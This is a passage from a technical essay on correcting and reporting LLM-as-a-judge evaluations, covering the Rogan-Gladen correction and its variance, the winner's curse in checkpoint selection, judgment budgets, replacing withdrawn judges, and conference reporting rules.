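In the error model, a judge turns a true win rate $w$ into a measured one, $W = b + (a-b)w$. A researcher who has estimates of $a$ and $b$ can run this formula backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests:

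$$\hat w = \frac{W - \hat b}{\hat a - \hat b}.$$

Human labels on a sample of the judged pairs give the estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, and the full set of verdicts gives $W$. For the earlier judge that favours the tuned style, with $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.40$, a measured win rate of 62.5% becomes $(0.625 - 0.40)/(0.85 - 0.40)$, or 50%, which removes the apparent lead.

The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. Its variance is approximately

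$$\frac{1}{(a-b)^2}\left[\frac{W(1-W)}{N} + \frac{(1-w)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0} + \frac{w^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of judged pairs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled pairs that the tuned model truly won and lost. Judging more pairs shrinks only the first term. The factor in front multiplies everything by about 5 for this judge, and by 100 for a judge whose $a$ and $b$ differ by only 0.1.

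The next table applies the formula to an even match with 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 62.5% | None, but wrong by 12.5 points |
| Correction with $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ | 50% | ±13 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6 points |

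The correction does worse here than ignoring the judge and counting the human labels. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, whereas prediction-powered inference also uses them to estimate how often the tuned model won. Lee and colleagues recognise that whether their method beats human labels alone depends on the judge's accuracy and the true score.

Their example makes the correction seem to need fewer labels than it would for a typical win rate. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example approves 30% of all answers, the same rate at which it approves wrong ones, so the corrected score is zero. In an even match, correcting the same judge would take about 640 labels for an interval that narrow, compared with about 385 for people working without a judge.

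The correction still works when the labelled sample and the test contain different shares of wins, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Evaluators might therefore label answers from one model and reuse the estimated error rates for others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that shortcut with two models whose true accuracy was known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

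| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Qwen ($a-b$ was 0.38) but barely for Gemma (0.09). Labelling both models' answers gave the right sign, but the estimate was still about 10 points too high. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and the judge's error rates looked similar, the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points.

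This shortcut is risky when comparing a tuned model with its starting checkpoint, because tuning can change the style that the judge reacts to. The labels should therefore come from both models' answers or, in a direct match, from the pairs in that match. Fiedler also recommends reporting $a-b$ for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. If $a-b$ is small or differs between the models, researchers should weaken the claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

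A human sample also needs several raters. On the SummEval summaries, Anand compared how much raters disagreed about particular systems with how much the systems really differed. The ratio was 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, against 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges. People agreed with each other less than the models did, but that doesn't make the models more accurate. Even with several raters, if they all prefer long answers, the corrected win rate will favour long answers too.

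### The winner's curse

The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. If $K$ checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the highest score will exceed the true one by about $1.2s$ on average when $K$ is 5 and $1.7s$ when $K$ is 15. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, $s$ is about 1.8 points, so the best of 15 would look about 3 points better than it is. The real effect is probably smaller, because checkpoints from the same training run make similar errors on the same prompts.

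Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores are inflated when the same questions are used to pick the best prompt, rather than the best checkpoint, and to report its score. Eleven models answered mathematics and law questions using prompts shortlisted by automatic search methods. The reported scores were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value.

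That range probably overstates the role of luck. The reference value comes from a rule that chooses almost evenly among the shortlisted prompts, so a truly better prompt would also exceed it. Another test in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison. It picked the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, and the scores were 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than when the same questions were used for both. Some of that drop may come from picking a slightly worse prompt with less data. Even so, 1.8 points is about 40% of SimPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO.

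The remedy is to choose the checkpoint and its settings on one set of prompts, then score that choice once on a separate set. If the same judge is used for both steps, the selection will still tend to favor the checkpoint that best matches that judge's preferences. Selecting with one judge and reporting scores from another reduces this bias.

Repeated use of a public benchmark creates a similar problem that no single paper can fix. Researchers have tested methods on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts for years, and they are more likely to develop and publish methods that score well. Some of those methods will have scored well partly by chance. New prompts would help, but they would make results harder to compare with earlier ones.

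### A worked budget

Comparing two models on 805 prompts, in both orders and with three judges, takes $805 \times 2 \times 3 = 4{,}830$ judgments. Repeating this for three training seeds raises the total to 14,490. At an illustrative price of one cent each, the judgments cost about $48 for one trained model and $145 for three.

A full round robin among the starting checkpoint, the new method, an equally tuned rival and an external model has six matches. Five involve at least one newly trained model and must be run with all three seeds, so the total is 77,280 judgments, or about $773. This assumes that each seed of the new method is compared only with the matching seed of the rival.

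Training usually costs far more. The SimPO run on Gemma took 16 hours. At that rate, trying 12 settings each for SimPO and DPO would take 384 hours, and training each final model with two extra seeds would add 64. Mahadik and colleagues' results support stopping the weaker DPO settings after about 30% of training, which would shorten the search.

Three seeds are also only a modest safeguard, since they can show that a method is unstable but are too few to establish a small lead. In Li's mathematics experiment, DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. If two methods both vary that much, the difference between their three-run averages has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

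Anand's pairwise variances show how to divide a limited number of judgments. The two floors marked "about" are calculated from Anand's published figures. All four floors apply to the difference between two scores against the same opponent.

| Design, with both orders | Judgments per model | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 805 prompts, one judge | 1,610 | 9.8 points |
| 268 prompts, three judges | 1,608 | About 7 points |
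| 805 prompts, two judges | 3,220 | 7.1 points |
| 805 prompts, three judges | 4,830 | About 6 points |

Using a third of the prompts and three times as many judges costs the same as the first design and detects smaller gains. This design does about as well as two judges on all 805 prompts, at half the cost. Anand found the same pattern when judges score one answer at a time. On MT-Bench, the best use of 120 calls was 30 prompts and four judges, and the best use of 1,080 calls was 108 prompts and ten judges. Asking the same judge to score the same answer again was never worth the money.

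Detecting SimPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO would take about six judges on all 805 prompts, and finding six that don't share many errors may be harder than paying for them.

A group with little money should first save its answers and verdicts, record exact judge versions, count unreadable replies, and choose the checkpoint on separate prompts, all of which are free. It can also remove average position bias without extra calls by showing the tuned answer first on a random half of the prompts, although this adds noise and doesn't show which verdicts would have changed with the order reversed. It should then spend money on judges from other families before adding more prompts.

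Which other checks can be cut depends on the claim. Someone releasing a model can skip the extra training seeds, because users will get that particular model. Someone proposing a training method needs those seeds, and needs the tuned rival more than the external model. About 200 human labels measure a win rate to within about 7 points, so they are worth buying if the claimed gain is large, but they are too few to confirm or rule out a gain of 2 or 3 points.

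A group that can't afford even this can limit its claim to what one named judge prefers. Tu and colleagues accept that their standard makes evaluation more expensive, but consider the cost necessary when the results will be used to justify deploying a model.

### Withdrawn judges and the strongest models

Companies withdraw old models, so a result from a closed judge may become impossible to repeat. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its 45 questions for documenting an evaluation. In answering them, researchers record the judge's version and the date they used it, say whether they offer an open-source alternative to a proprietary judge, and, for evaluations that change over time, describe plans for maintaining or retiring the system. An open judge may be less accurate, but anyone can keep a copy. Saving the policy's answers matters even more, because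 later judges can then score them.

Replacing a judge also breaks comparisons with older scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes testing the new judge on a fixed set of answers from the same domain before it scores anything important. The result determines what to do next:

- If the new judge can no longer tell the answers apart, researchers should withhold its scores.
- If it ranks the answers differently, they should rescore the old answers.
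- If it is only harsher or more lenient overall, they can convert between the old and new scores.

A newer judge can shift scores in either direction, so researchers can't tell from its release date which correction to make. The test also relies on the old judge's scores for the fixed set, so researchers need to save those scores while that judge is still available. Until a replacement is established, they can report results from the benchmark's standard configuration beside those from the stricter one. On AlpacaEval 2, this adds 805 judgments per model, a sixth of the number the three-judge design requires.

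The developer of the strongest available model has a harder problem, because no better judge exists. Adding weaker judges from other companies can reveal differences in preference, but all of them may miss a wrong answer. Human experts can supply labels, but Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the policy can at most halve the number needed. The developer can do without a judge where a program can check the answers. Neither expert labels nor programmatic checks are satisfactory for assessing helpfulness or tone at scale, so there the developer may only be able to report which judges preferred the new model and how often people agreed with them.

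### Adoption so far

Conferences have strengthened general reporting rules. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing, requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), it announced that accepted papers would appear with their completed checklists, starting with EMNLP 2025. One question covers error bars and whether a result is a maximum, an average or a single run, which would reveal some cases of the winner's curse, but an author can answer it fully without measuring the judge's errors.

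NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track and now explicitly treats evaluation as a subject of research. This gives studies of judges a clearer venue, but it doesn't by itself change what a paper on a new training method must report. Proposals aimed directly at such papers, including *LLJ Cards* and the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), are recommendations that authors can ignore.

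Benchmark maintainers have built in some of the less expensive controls. When run as supplied, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-V2 control for answer order and for length or style, but authors can still publish a score from one judge.

Benchmark maintainers could make several judges the default and keep a fixed set of answers for testing replacement judges, which would spread the effort across every paper that uses the benchmark. But one human-labelled sample can't correct everyone's results, because a judge's error rates differ from model to model. Each research group would still have to label some of its own model's answers.
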